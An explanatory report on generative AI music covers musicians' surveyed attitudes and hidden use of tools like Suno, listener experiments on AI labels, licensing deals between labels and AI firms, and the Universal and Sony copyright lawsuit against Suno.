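The surveys also asked musicians what they think of AI. A fifth of the Sonarworks respondents felt positive about it, and the rest were split about equally between neutral and negative. Among Tracklib's followers, 17% were in favour, 45% neutral and 38% against. In Teosto's survey of Finns, 72% were negative. That looks far worse, but the published chart has no neutral answer, so indifferent respondents had to choose a side.

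Questions about income have the same problem. Moises and Water & Music asked 983 people who earned money from music how AI as an industry-wide trend had affected their income in the past year. More than a quarter said it had increased, fewer than 4% said it had decreased, and 56% saw no change. About four in five of the Finnish respondents thought AI was already reducing their income, but Teosto's chart shows only rises and falls, while most people in the Moises survey answered "no change". The two groups probably differ, since one consists mostly of an AI company's customers, but the wording makes the difference look larger than it is.

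Opinion also depends heavily on the task. In the Tracklib survey, 57% favoured assistive uses such as stem separation and mastering, while 82% opposed generating full songs from text prompts. In the Sonarworks survey, the most common worry was a loss of originality, at 77%, compared with 42% for job losses. A mastering tool doesn't threaten originality in the way a song generator might. Young musicians aren't notably keener on AI. Opposition in the Muse Group survey was highest among 18- to 24-year-olds, at 28%, and in Finland people under 35 were the most negative age group, though only by a few points.

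Much of this research covers rich, English-speaking countries, but de Rijk and Prey (2026), in *Musicians at work in the platform and AI era*, studied Brazil, Chile, the Netherlands, Nigeria and South Korea. They surveyed 1,198 musicians in March 2025, a quarter of whom had earned nothing from music in the previous year, and interviewed 27 of them that November about AI and other matters. Attitudes were "generally cautious but not alarmist". Many thought that AI couldn't replace them because it lacks authenticity and emotion and can't perform live. CHICKA dee, a Korean singer-songwriter, disagreed. She said that if AI can find a sound in a second that artists spend months looking for, "there is no room for me as an artist". The interviews show how musicians reason about AI, but 27 people in five countries are too few to measure how common each view is.

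### Has anything changed?

Shulman claimed a shift in early 2026, and only repeated surveys can test that. Tracklib has surveyed music producers about their AI use at least twice. Music Business Worldwide's *25% of music producers are now using AI, survey says* reported the earlier result, and the figure rose to 32% by October 2025. The use of AI to generate music grew faster. In the earlier survey, 21.2% of AI users generated elements for their songs, or about 5% of all respondents. By October 2025, 31% of AI users did, or about 10% of all respondents. The share making entire songs went from under 1% to about 2%. If Tracklib recruited people in the same way both times, the use of generators among its followers roughly doubled from a very low level.

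Among LANDR's respondents, 69% also said they were using more AI tools than a year earlier. This figure relies on their memory, and someone who went from two tools to three counts as much as someone who had just started using AI.

But the share of Teosto's respondents with a positive attitude to AI in music fell from 43% in 2023 to 28% in the survey of December 2024 and January 2025. The share who thought AI-generated content could be real art fell from 36% to 13%. In Britain, *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Moore, 2026) reports the second survey of members by the collecting society PRS for Music. Of more than 2,630 respondents, 79% worried about competition from AI-generated music, five percentage points more than in August 2023. A larger share than in 2023 also said they understood how AI is used to create music, so ignorance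 is not an obvious explanation for the worry.

One Finnish result did move towards comfort, at least with licensing. In 2023, 49% would have let music generators use their work in return for payment, and by the second survey 64% would. The profession had also become more hostile to AI music over that period. The two changes are compatible, since someone who expects AI companies to use their work anyway would rather be paid for it.

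None of these comparisons settles Shulman's claim about timing. Tracklib's latest survey was in October 2025, and PRS published its results on 29 January 2026, when the shift he describes had barely begun. Muse Group ran its survey at the right time, in March, but only once. Comparing its 70% with Tracklib's 32% would suggest an enormous rise in five months, but nearly all of it would come from surveying different people. Comparisons with the largest survey, Goldmedia's *AI and Music*, have the same problem. About a third of its 15,073 respondents, members of the German and French collecting societies, had used AI in late 2023, against 47% of the Finns a year later. Some of that gap may be growth, and some may be a difference between countries.

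### What insiders see

People inside the business give higher estimates than the surveys do. The boldest is Young Guru's guess that more than half of sample-based hip-hop tracks now use AI-generated samples, which is a share of tracks rather than of producers. If a tenth of producers used such samples, as in the Tracklib survey, each would have to make nine times as many tracks as the others to account for half the total. That seems too many, but the survey covered Tracklib's followers, who work in every genre, and the practice may be far more common in hip-hop. Young Guru could be right, or he could be generalising from the producers who send him their work.

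The Decoder reported that David Baron, another producer, is convinced AI-generated music has already reached the Billboard charts. His claim is easier to believe because a single song would make it true, but for the same reason it is almost no evidence of how many producers use the tools.

Shulman's own estimate has a more predictable bias, since songwriters who use Suno are more likely to meet him. This bias can even make Suno use appear to grow when it hasn't. Suppose 200 of 1,000 songwriters use Suno, and before the camps began he had met a quarter of the users (50) and one in twenty of the others (40). Then 56% of the songwriters he knew used Suno, compared with 20% overall.

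If a year later Shulman met half of the users but still only one in twenty of the others, he would know 100 users and 40 non-users. The share of AI users among the songwriters he knew would have risen to 71%, even if no more songwriters had started using AI. Suno's camps and private VIP programme could easily have had this effect, and Shulman would have been honestly reporting what he saw.

### Who says so in public

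The comparison with Ozempic, which Shulman has repeated to The Guardian, implies that music professionals use Suno but don't admit it. This is hard to disprove, because people who hide their use of Suno are as silent about it as people who don't use it.

There is independent evidence that some musicians hide their use of AI. According to The Decoder's summary, Rolling Stone found a habit of "don't ask, don't tell" among leading producers and songwriters who feared a backlash. Their cautionary example is the singer Teddy Swims, who drew heavy criticism after admitting that he had used AI. Major labels have no software that reliably detects AI music and rely on an honour system, so a producer who says nothing is unlikely to be exposed. Entrepreneur's *‘You Are Somehow a Villain If You Use It’* covered an earlier Sonarworks study and likewise reported that many producers used AI in secret.

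A few professionals, however, have spoken under their own names, including Autumn Rowe, Joe Nichols and Timbaland. Most are in a position that makes it easier to be open. Nichols could say that he had recorded "Say La V" himself and that its writers had used Suno only for the demo. Timbaland has worked with Suno. A session producer with no public following has less protection if a client objects.

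Surveys seem to disagree about whether musicians would disclose their use of AI. Sound On Sound's *Pirate reveal AI in music survey results* reported that over half of musicians would conceal it. Pirate, which runs studios, had surveyed 1,141 musicians in Britain, the United States and Germany, a quarter of whom had tried AI in their productions. By contrast, only 6% of the Sonarworks respondents said they would prefer to hide it deliberately.

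The Sonarworks answers explain much of the difference. A large majority chose either full transparency or "situational disclosure", which means acknowledging AI if somebody asks, but listeners hardly ever get to ask. A producer who never mentions Suno but wouldn't lie about it counts as part of the transparent majority in this survey, but as one of the silent professionals in the Ozempic comparison. The 6% are therefore those who would actively conceal their use, and the number who simply keep quiet must be larger.

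Producers do tend to support making everyone disclose AI use. One attraction of such a rule is that nobody would have to be the first to disclose. In the Tracklib survey, 83% thought artists should have to disclose AI use when they send music to streaming services. Many of them were asking this only of other people, since 68% of the sample didn't use AI. But even if every non-user agreed, the other 15 points must have come from users, who made up 32% of the sample, so at least 47% of users wanted a rule that would apply to themselves.

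### Does an AI label make people like a song less?

Musicians who don't disclose their AI use assume that listeners would think less of the music if they knew. The cleanest way to test this is to play people identical audio with different labels, so that the music can't explain any difference in ratings.

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, made 76 instrumental clips with Suno 3.5 and a rival generator, Stable Audio, and randomly divided 178 listeners into three groups. They told the first group that AI had composed the music and the second that it came from film soundtracks. The third had to guess whether each clip was by a human or AI. Each listener rated 18 clips from 1 to 5. Average liking was 2.88 with the AI label and 3.18 with the soundtrack label, a difference of about six-tenths of a standard deviation across songs.

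That gap shrank to 0.21 points when the researchers allowed for differences between listeners, including their attitudes to AI. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.02 to 0.43, is compatible with no effect and also with a fairly large one. The label "film soundtrack" may also have raised the ratings by suggesting a professional production, and the group that had to guess gave the clips 2.87, almost the same as the group with the AI label. Listeners rated Suno's clips 0.59 points higher than Stable Audio's, a bigger difference than any label made. Suno has since replaced version 3.5 several times.

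Other experiments give mixed results. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 studies but did not calculate an average effect because the designs differed too much. In one study, 120 people heard identical piano performances attributed to either a human pianist or an autonomous AI piano, and liked those attributed to the AI less. A series of five experiments found this effect for classical music but little or none for some electronic music, where listeners may expect machines.

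Pop is the closest of these genres to what most Suno users make. PsyPost's *An AI label fails to trigger negative bias* describes a study in which Suqi Chia and colleagues put random labels on AI-generated pop songs. According to He and Sun, 64 people heard eight songs, and the songs labeled as AI generally did no worse and got higher ratings for positive emotion. A study of 64 people could easily miss a small bias against the AI label, but a large one should have shown up.

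An AI label might change more than a song's rating. In the second study of Wu and Holmes's *Is there a “mind” behind the music?*, 300 participants imagined fewer and less engaging stories as they listened when they believed that AI had composed the music, whether or not it had. University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music* (2026) describes three studies by Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe. In the abstract, 88% of people preferred human-made music, but within 60 seconds of listening, they rated the same AI-generated song as highly with an AI label as with a human one. They remained 15–25% less willing to endorse it, for example by sharing it or exploring the artist's other work.

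Willingness to pay may track endorsement more closely than it tracks ratings. Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* also describes a working paper by the economists Jana Friedrichsen, Julia Schwarz and Michel Clement, who found that people would pay less for AI-generated music once they knew its origin, mainly because of pop listeners. This fits with Chia's result if people can enjoy a song and still think it is worth less.

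Musicians have good reason to worry about this, because their careers depend on people who share songs, buy tickets and come back for the next release. But most of the experiments tell listeners that AI composed or performed the whole piece. A singer who used Suno for a demo and then recorded the song with a band would have much less to disclose. One small study in the review, with 57 participants, included tracks made by people and AI together. Listeners found these especially hard to identify and were cautiously open to such collaboration. Professionals who use AI only to assist them may therefore expect a harsher reaction than most listeners would have, though Teddy Swims's experience suggests that a hostile minority can be enough to cause trouble.

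### Counting people who keep quiet

Hidden use affects surveys as well as interviews. Anonymity makes it safer to answer honestly, but people who think of AI as cheating may still deny using it or skip the survey. People who have built a business on AI have no such hesitation. Surveys therefore undercount the first group and overrepresent the second, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

The trend is even harder to measure, because a change in candour looks like a change in use. Suppose that half of all songwriters used Suno in both 2025 and 2026. If 40% of those users admitted it in the first year and 60% in the second, a survey would show use rising from 20% to 30%, although actual use had not changed. Shulman described something similar, with wide use in 2025 and greater openness in 2026. If he is right, a survey that shows more users in 2026 may reflect only the greater openness.

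Researchers who study drug use and tax evasion use a method called randomised response to encourage honest answers. Each person secretly tosses a coin, says yes on heads whatever the truth, and answers honestly on tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular yes is true, but researchers can still estimate the rate from the total. If 60% say yes, about 50% did so because of the coin. The other 10% came from the half who answered honestly, so the true rate is about 20%. The method needs a large sample because the coin determines about half of the answers, and it works only if people trust it.

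Suno could more easily match its accounts against the names of credited songwriters and producers, and publish how many were active in each month since the middle of 2025. Some would have registered under other names, but the counts wouldn't depend on people admitting that they use Suno.

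## Why have some music companies signed licences with AI firms?

Licences are easier to count than songwriters who keep quiet about Suno, because companies usually announce them in press releases. They are evidence only that the companies are comfortable with licensing. In June 2024 all three major labels sued Suno and its closest rival, Udio, for training models on their recordings without permission. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both companies in November 2025.

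| Date | Rights holder | AI company | What the agreement covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2025 | Universal | Udio | Recordings and compositions; ends a lawsuit |
| 19 November 2025 | Warner | Udio | Recordings and compositions; ends a lawsuit |
| November 2025 | Universal, Sony and Warner | Klay | Recordings and compositions |
| 25 November 2025 | Warner | Suno | New licensed models and opt-in products; ends a lawsuit |
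| By April 2026 | Believe, the publisher Kobalt, and Merlin, which negotiates for independent labels | Udio and ElevenLabs | Music licences |
| 12 August 2026 | BMG | Suno | Recordings and compositions; settles past use |
| 8 September 2026 | Believe | Suno | Music by artists and labels that take part |

Universal Music Group (2025) described its agreement with Udio as a "compensatory legal settlement" with new licences in addition, so Udio presumably paid for past copying. Warner's agreement with Udio also covers copyrights in both recordings and compositions, according to Bloomberg's *Warner Music Ends IP Suit With AI Song Generator Udio* (2025). Klay was a little-known start-up when it signed all three major labels and their publishing arms. By signing with Klay, Sony showed that it is willing to license an AI music company, even though it has not settled with Suno or Udio.

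When Shulman described a market shift in April 2026, Warner was the only company in the table with a Suno licence. On 30 April Denis Ladegaillerie, the chief executive of Believe, said that "two or three months ago" everyone still thought Suno might get licences, but that this now looked unlikely for its existing models. At least one large distributor was therefore turning against Suno that spring, even though songwriters may have been warming to it.

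### What Warner and Suno agreed

Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group strikes ‘landmark’ deal with Suno* reports that, under the announced terms, Suno would launch licensed models in 2026, retire its existing ones and restrict downloads. Suno also bought Songkick, a service that helps fans find concerts, from Warner. Suno's Jack Brody later told Axios that Suno's agreements include revenue sharing with rights holders, but would not disclose the terms.

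Rolling Stone India reported that neither company had disclosed the settlement's financial terms. Wikipedia puts the settlement at $500 million, but no primary source supports that figure. It may come from descriptions of the dispute, since TheWrap's headline, *Warner Music Group Settles $500 Million Suno Lawsuit, Sets AI Partnership*, uses it to describe the lawsuit rather than a payment.

The companies said that artists and songwriters would have "full control" over the use of their names, images, likenesses, voices and compositions in new AI-generated music. That list omits recordings and covers new songs rather than training. A singer signed to Warner could refuse to let fans generate songs in her voice, but Suno might still train a model on her albums because Warner owns the recordings. The contract may give her more protection than the announcement did, but neither company has published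 it. Universal's artists have a broader choice. They can opt in or out of AI training itself, according to Michigan Public's *The grueling fight over who profits from AI music* (2026).

### What Suno trained v6 on

When Shulman announced v6 on 9 September 2026, he named Warner, BMG and Believe as partners but did not say which recordings the new models were trained on. In *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*, Constantin (2026) called this omission "a significant gap" in a launch that depended on the difference between licensed and disputed models.

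Reports differ on which data Suno used. Schwarzkopp (2026) wrote in *Suno launcht neues Modell mit lizenzierten Daten* that Suno was using only licensed data. Axios reported that Suno had combined licensed Warner music with data from its own users, and also drawn on technical lessons and user preferences from its earlier models.

Brody's account is closer to the Axios version. He said v6 was "trained entirely from scratch" on different data from its predecessors, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music, BMG* (2026). He said it drew on data licensed from the partners, user data and, most importantly, what the team had learned about what users want, along with other research. He also said none of the data came from Universal or Sony. Suno added that "user data" meant people's preferences between songs, not the audio they upload.

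The licensed training music probably came mostly from Warner at first. BMG signed four weeks before the launch and Believe signed the day before, which left little or no time to train on their music. Axios reported that Suno was still adding their music.

"Exclusively licensed" could be accurate about the recordings and still omit an indirect use of unlicensed music. Suppose a user asked an older model for a soul ballad in 2025, got two versions and preferred the one with strings. If Suno used that choice to train v6, the new model would lean towards strings without processing an unlicensed recording. But the older model had learned to make soul ballads partly from unlicensed recordings. Suno has not said whether it used such choices directly in training or whether its engineers simply knew by then what people like. Within ten days of the launch, Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and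 UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that the two labels were alleging an indirect use of unlicensed music.

Users keep the songs they made with Suno's old models after those models are retired. Suno's *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026) promises that every existing song will stay in users' libraries, where they can still play it, share it and base covers and remixes on it. A user can therefore have v6 make a new version of a song from a retired, unlicensed model.

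### Walled gardens and downloads

Udio and Suno agreed to different terms for what happens to a finished song. Universal wanted a walled garden, where users can play AI songs but not download them or release them elsewhere. WBUR (2026) reported that Udio stopped all downloads after the settlement, and that many frustrated users left because they could no longer download their own tracks.

Keeping AI songs on Udio protects labels in two ways. Streaming services generally pay rights holders from a shared pot according to their share of plays, so a popular AI song on Spotify leaves less for everyone else, which can't happen if the song never leaves Udio. Labels can also find a fan's altered version of a hit on Udio, charge for it or have Udio remove it. The first benefit is small so far. Ladegaillerie put AI-generated content at less than 0.5% of streams, which would cost other rights holders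 less than $5 of every $1,000 in the pot.

Walled gardens are a problem for people who want to use the music outside the generator. A Nashville songwriter needs a file to send a demo to a publisher, and a hip-hop producer needs one to move a sample into other software. If every generator were a walled garden, most of the professional use that Shulman described would be impossible, whatever songwriters thought of AI. Ladegaillerie likewise considers walled gardens fine for people experimenting with artists' work but unsuitable for artists who use AI in their own.

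Udio has few songs in circulation, though its ban on downloads may not be the only reason. AI Musicpreneur reports a sample of AI tracks in which Suno made 90.4% and Udio made less than 1%. It attributes Udio's share entirely to the ban. But ElevenLabs, which is best known for synthetic voices and had no such settlement with Universal, also made less than 1%.

Udio's planned replacement, reportedly called Starstruck, is for fans. They would choose an artist who has opted in and one of that artist's recordings, then generate a cover, a remix or a new track. Andrew Sanchez, Udio's chief executive, told the Associated Press that users "want to have an anchor to their favorite artists". That may be true of fans, but the rights holders would reportedly own whatever users generate, so a songwriter would gain little from making a demo this way.

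Suno kept downloads but limited them from 3 September 2026. Paul Sinclair, its chief music officer, had argued in February for "open studios, not walled gardens". Subscribers on Pro, the cheaper plan, could download 20 songs a month and those on Premier 60, and both could buy more. Free users got seven downloads in total, for personal use only. Music Business Worldwide's *Suno limits Pro subscribers to 20 song downloads per month* pointed out that this free allowance was slightly more generous than the Warner announcement, which had promised no free downloads.

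Suno said the caps would make it harder for "bad actors to mass-export music". They restrict individuals much more than total downloads. If seven in eight of Suno's two million subscribers are on the $10 plan, as its average revenue suggests, the caps still permit 50 million downloads a month. That is about 22 times the number of fully AI-generated tracks the streaming service Deezer was receiving in April, which was about 75,000 a day, or 2.25 million a month. Suno also exempted Premier subscribers who download through Suno Studio. The exemption suits producers, who may export dozens of stems for one song, but it also lets anyone avoid the cap if they pay $30 a month and do the extra work.

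### Believe's reversal

Believe is a French company that distributes recordings by independent artists and owns TuneCore, a service for musicians who release their own music. On 30 April 2026 it began automatically blocking tracks made partly or fully on what it called "pirate studios", including Suno. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore are blocking distribution of Generative AI tracks*, Believe's chief executive, Denis Ladegaillerie, said that the company's software could identify the model behind a track and had become "99% reliable".

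Believe could therefore block a rap track with a generated sample but not a record like "Say La V", which contains no generated audio. Ladegaillerie did not explain the 99% figure. If it means the detector flags one human-made track in a hundred, Believe would wrongly block 1,000 of every 100,000 such tracks.

Ladegaillerie objected to Suno training its models without licences, not to AI music as such. He called the models' output illegal, although no US court had ruled on that, and warned other distributors that they were building "a litigation time bomb". Believe announced licences with Udio and ElevenLabs on the same day, and a week later *Google Flow Music and Believe bring next-gen tools to artists* (Forsgren, 2026) described a partnership to offer Google's music generator to Believe's artists.

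Just over four months later, Believe became Suno's partner. Believe (2026) said the change "reflects the progress achieved in recent months for artists". Artists and labels who agreed to have their music included in Suno's new models would be paid. Believe and TuneCore would again distribute songs made on Suno, but only those made with the new models. In *A New Partnership with Believe and TuneCore*, Suno chief Shulman (2026) credited "many candid conversations" and said the company's new watermarks and download limits would apply to music that Believe distributed.

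Believe kept to its stated rule of blocking unlicensed models. In April Ladegaillerie had limited his pessimism to "the models they've already trained on", and Suno retired those. But the rule is partly circular, because Believe itself helped make Suno a licensed company by signing with it. Universal and Sony, which own far more music, had still not signed.

Believe also had a commercial reason to relent. In a review of 1,551 AI-made recordings, more than 90% of the most popular tracks came from Suno, and the rival distributor DistroKid handled over 75% of them. A musician whom TuneCore turned away could use DistroKid instead. Neither Believe nor Suno has said that this mattered, but a distributor that depends on a steady supply of self-released songs would have noticed that musicians had this alternative.

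### What the labels gain

Warner's Robert Kyncl said the company signed with Suno in November 2025 because Suno was "rapidly scaling, both in users and monetization", and Warner had seized the chance to shape its models. Warner was unlikely to quickly stop a company that had just raised $250 million, but it could take a share of the income. Hypebot, a music industry news site, has written about labels also receiving equity stakes, though the terms Warner and Suno announced include no shares.

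Warner now earns money when people make music as well as when they listen to it. In a staff note quoted in Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026), Kyncl said this income would grow as Spotify, Udio, Klay and others launched similar products. It may still be small. Suno's annual recurring revenue is $300 million, a little under a third of BMG's 2025 revenue. If Suno paid out a fifth of that (an invented figure), all labels and publishers would share $60 million a year. The licences make more sense as a bet on Suno's growth than as a source of income today.

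A contract can also give a label terms that a court may not. Damages compensate for past copying, and an injunction can stop some future copying. Warner obtained limits on downloads, a date for the end of the old models and a role in designing the new ones. Kyncl told staff that licensing was the "most effective lever" for protecting artists, though he still considered litigation and legislation important.

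Trials are expensive and hard to predict, so both sides have good reasons to settle even if each still believes it is right. Suppose a label has an even chance of winning $200 million from an AI company, and each side would spend $20 million on lawyers. On average, a trial would earn the label $80 million and cost the AI company $120 million, so any settlement between those sums would leave both better off. Losing could also cost the label licence income from other AI companies, which would have much less reason to pay if a court ruled that training on recordings was fair use. If the AI company lost, every other rights holder could sue it.

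Warner licenses AI companies that pay, but this does not show that its view of AI in general has changed. In August 2026, a month before v6 came out, Warner and Sony sued Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Warner says Anthropic has not paid, and the two companies accused it of one of the largest thefts of intellectual property in history.

### Who gets the money

Kyncl promised in the staff note that Warner's artists and songwriters would share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers. In Engadget's *Suno trained its v6 AI music models with help from Warner*, Brody said that the partnership would generate revenue for the partners from launch day, and that later products for remixing participating artists' music would bring those artists additional income. According to Constantin, the labels get paid now and the artists get paid when "a product that does not exist yet arrives". Both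 accounts could be right if Warner passes on part of its subscription money, but it has not published a formula for doing so.

The amounts per song may be tiny in any case. BMG represents more than three million songs and recordings, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno inks global licensing deal with BMG*. If Suno paid BMG $6 million a year (another invented figure), each song or recording would earn about $2 on average before BMG took its share.

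Session musicians may get nothing from these licences. They usually earn a fee for playing on a recording, whereas the featured artist has a royalty contract with the label. In June 2026 the American Federation of Musicians, the union for instrumentalists in the United States and Canada, filed a lawsuit in New York against Universal and Warner, but not Sony, for licensing its members' recordings to AI companies "without compensation or credit".

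The case depends on a clause in the union's contract with the labels. The clause, quoted in the American Federation of Musicians' *First Amended Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2026), applies when a label uses a recording "for a purpose not covered by this Agreement". The label must then pay the musicians what they would have earned under the union agreement for that other purpose. If that agreement set a fee of $300, for example, the label would owe each musician $300. The union argues that training a music generator is a new use of this kind, and says the contract covers thousands of the licensed recordings.

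Universal replied that the clause is "a rate-conversion provision, not an open-ended royalty provision", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians’ union files amended lawsuit against Universal and Warner* (2026). The clause reprices a recording session at the rate from another union agreement, and Universal argues that it covers only uses for which such a rate exists. Warner accused the union of trying to put "a judicial thumb on the negotiation scales", since the two sides were already bargaining over AI in their next contract.

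Universal's reading fits the payment clause well, because the clause bases what a label owes on another agreement, and the complaint does not identify one for AI training. The union's case looks stronger on disclosure. The contract also requires labels to tell the union which recordings they have put to a new use, and a label can do that without knowing the payment rate. The union says both companies refused to do so. That refusal explains why so much of the complaint rests on "information and belief", the legal phrase for claims a plaintiff cannot yet prove.

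Universal said outside court that its AI licences ensure "artists and songwriters" are compensated, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US musicians union sues UMG and Warner Music* (2026). A hired guitarist usually doesn't count as either. But Houghton (2026) goes too far in writing, in *AFM Union Battles UMG and Warner Over AI Licensing Payouts*, that labels keep "100% of the proceeds", since Universal and Warner both say they pay artists and nobody outside has seen the contracts. In mid-September Judge Edgardo Ramos was considering the companies' motions to dismiss the case. If he denies them, the companies may have to hand over the contracts and reveal which recordings they licensed.

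### Licences and approval

A licence shows that a company expects to do better with the contract than without it. In July 2026, BMG and other music companies proposed keeping unauthorised AI recordings off the official charts, and in August BMG signed with Suno. The two decisions are consistent if BMG objects to unpaid use, but they give little evidence of whether anyone there thinks generated songs are good for music. They give even less evidence of what the musicians on its records think, because those musicians did not negotiate the deal.

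Opt-in schemes should give better evidence of artists' approval, because each artist decides whether to join. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie already lets fans change the lyrics and production of his songs on Suno, and he told Axios that this kind of listening "will be huge". None of the announcements gives the number of artists who have joined him or declined. Even if many had joined, that would not prove they approved of AI music, since Teosto's respondents became more willing to license their work while their opinion of AI music got worse.

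## Why are Universal and Sony still suing?

Universal and Sony have both licensed music to other AI companies, so their dispute with Suno is over its terms rather than AI music as such. On 7 April 2026, the same month as Shulman's "market shift" interview, the Financial Times reported that Universal's talks with Suno had made little progress in recent months. Sony had no deal either. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno’s licensing talks with major labels in limbo with ‘no path forward’*, which relayed the story, the labels objected to how Suno distributes AI-generated songs. A person involved in the talks said there was "no path forward with the current proposal".

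Universal had already got Udio to agree to a walled garden, where users can't download their songs, but Suno wanted to keep downloads. The lawsuits are therefore evidence about the industry's comfort with licensing, but only weak evidence about its approval of AI.

### The first case

The major labels sued Suno in federal court in Massachusetts in June 2024 and brought a parallel case against Udio in New York, according to Akin Gump's *Copyright Allegations Levied Against Music Generators* (2024). Judge F. Dennis Saylor IV is hearing the Suno case, in which Universal and Sony are the only remaining plaintiffs.

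The labels listed 560 recordings, which they called a sample because they didn't know what else Suno had used. Their trade body, the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), had asked Suno for a complete list of its training material and an account of all its revenue. According to Suno's *Opposition to Plaintiffs' Second Motion for Leave to Amend Complaint* (2026), Suno refused because it treats its training data as a commercial secret. The labels sued two months after the request.

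Suno has admitted most of the facts. It told the court that building the service meant showing its program tens of millions of recordings, which "presumably included recordings whose rights are owned by the Plaintiffs", as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. It described the collection as "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. In May 2025 it told the labels that it had downloaded audio from YouTube with the tools YT-DL and YT-DLP.

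The labels could then inspect the training data. In the two months to 2 January 2026, they used Audible Magic, which recognises recordings by their sound, to search it for their own recordings. They found at least 61,026 and called that "only a small fraction" of the matches. Suno has tried to keep the total size of its training data secret, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony urge court to reject Suno's bid*.

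Nobody seriously disputes that Suno copied a lot of music. The labels' first claim is that this copying infringed their copyrights, and Suno's main defence is fair use. The labels do not currently allege that the songs Suno generates are infringing copies, but they have reserved the right to do so if they find that the songs reuse parts of their recordings.

### The lock on YouTube

The second claim concerns how Suno got the recordings. It rests on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law from 1998 that protects digital locks. The law makes it illegal to break a lock that controls access to a work. If a lock only prevents copying, the law forbids dealing in tools for breaking it, but not breaking the lock itself. Suno used such tools and didn't sell them, so the claim depends on which kind of lock YouTube has.

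Saylor (2026), in *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ First Motion to Amend the Complaint*, summarized the labels' account of how YouTube protects its video files. Every video has two addresses. Visitors see the address of the page where the video plays. The file itself has a second, hidden address, which YouTube encrypts with a "rolling cipher", a formula that changes from time to time. YT-DL and YT-DLP get past the cipher and download the file, a practice known as stream ripping.

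Suno argues that the cipher restricts only copying, not access, because anyone can play the songs on YouTube for free. It relies on a case about printer cartridges, in which an appeals court reasoned that a lock on the back door doesn't control access to a house if the front door has no lock.

Saylor thought DVDs were a closer comparison. Film studios encrypt their discs, and only licensed players have the keys. An appeals court held that a company that decrypted discs with other software had broken an access lock, even though anyone with a licensed player could watch them. Saylor wrote that, by Suno's reasoning, the encryption would stop being an access lock if studios gave away a player with every disc. If YouTube's own player has to go through the cipher, there is no way to reach the video without it.

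On 18 August 2026 the judge allowed the labels to add the claim, but he ruled only that it was plausible. He did not yet know how the two programs work. If they obtain and use a key the way YouTube's player does, they may not have circumvented the lock, since earlier courts held that using an authorised process without permission is not circumvention. Suno could therefore win on this point even if the cipher is an access lock.

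Judge Alvin Hellerstein had let Sony pursue the same claim against Udio in April, as Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reported. Two days after his own ruling, Saylor also let the claim proceed in a proposed class action by the country singer Tony Justice, which Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno* (2026) describes.

The law allows up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, so if Suno ripped each of the 560 recordings once, the most it could owe on this claim is $1.4 million. The claim matters more as a way to counter Suno's fair use defence. In 2025 a judge in California held that Anthropic could train its models on books it had obtained legitimately, but did not extend this to building a library from pirated copies. Anthropic then settled the case for $1.5 billion. Complete Music Update's *Universal and Sony file amended Suno lawsuit after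 judge gives all clear* (2026) explains that the labels want to show that Suno also obtained its copies illegally.

### Fair use, factor by factor

US courts decide fair use by weighing four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the copied work, the amount copied and the effect on the market for the work.

Suno can cite two 2025 rulings, in cases against Anthropic and Meta, in which judges found that training a language model was highly transformative, meaning that it served a new purpose. Suno adds that its copying took place out of public view and that its product makes "wholly new music". The labels can answer that a language model also writes code and explains tax forms, whereas Suno copied songs to make songs, and did so to earn money. On this view, training is a new use of the copied songs, but the product serves the same purpose they do. The labels have a better argument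 about purpose than the book authors had against Anthropic and Meta.

The nature of the work favours the labels, because copyright protects creative works such as songs more strongly than factual ones. But judges rarely give this factor much weight.

The amount copied looks bad for Suno, which copied millions of whole recordings. But courts also consider how much of the original reaches the public, which may be none if listeners can't hear the labels' recordings in Suno's songs. It helps Suno on this point that the labels chose not to challenge the songs themselves.

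The effect on the market is often the most important factor. The labels don't allege the simplest harm, which would be songs that copy a hit and replace it, but they can claim to have lost licence fees. Suno's agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe support that claim, because they show that AI companies will pay for training music. Suno's best reply is that the argument is circular, because a label loses a fee only if Suno needed permission, which is the question before the court. Both California judges rejected this kind of loss in cases about books, though the market for licensing music for AI training is now much easier to see.

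Universal and Sony have asked for the terms of Warner's agreement with Suno, which could show what a licence is worth. A magistrate judge sided with Suno, and the labels asked Judge Saylor to overrule him, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG*.

### Market dilution

The labels' other argument about the market, called market dilution, is that AI-generated songs can harm the market for human-made ones by competing in huge numbers, even if they copy none of them. If courts accept this argument, an AI company could lose on the most important factor even if it has never generated a recognisable copy of an existing song.

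Judge Vince Chhabria gave the theory its best-known support in the case against Meta. He thought a flood of AI-generated books could crowd out human authors, and that this would often defeat a fair use defence. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors who sued had offered no meaningful evidence of such harm. The US Copyright Office also supported the theory in a May 2025 report. Judge William Alsup rejected it in the Anthropic case, comparing it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Appeals courts could adopt either view.

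The theory fits music better than books because a generator can make a finished song in under a minute and listeners often let a service choose what to play next. In a brief for another case, the RIAA and the National Music Publishers' Association argued that AI songs "flood streaming platforms" and "dilute royalty pools", according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). They cited Deezer, which was receiving over 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in November 2025, 34% of all deliveries. By July 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, more than half of all deliveries.

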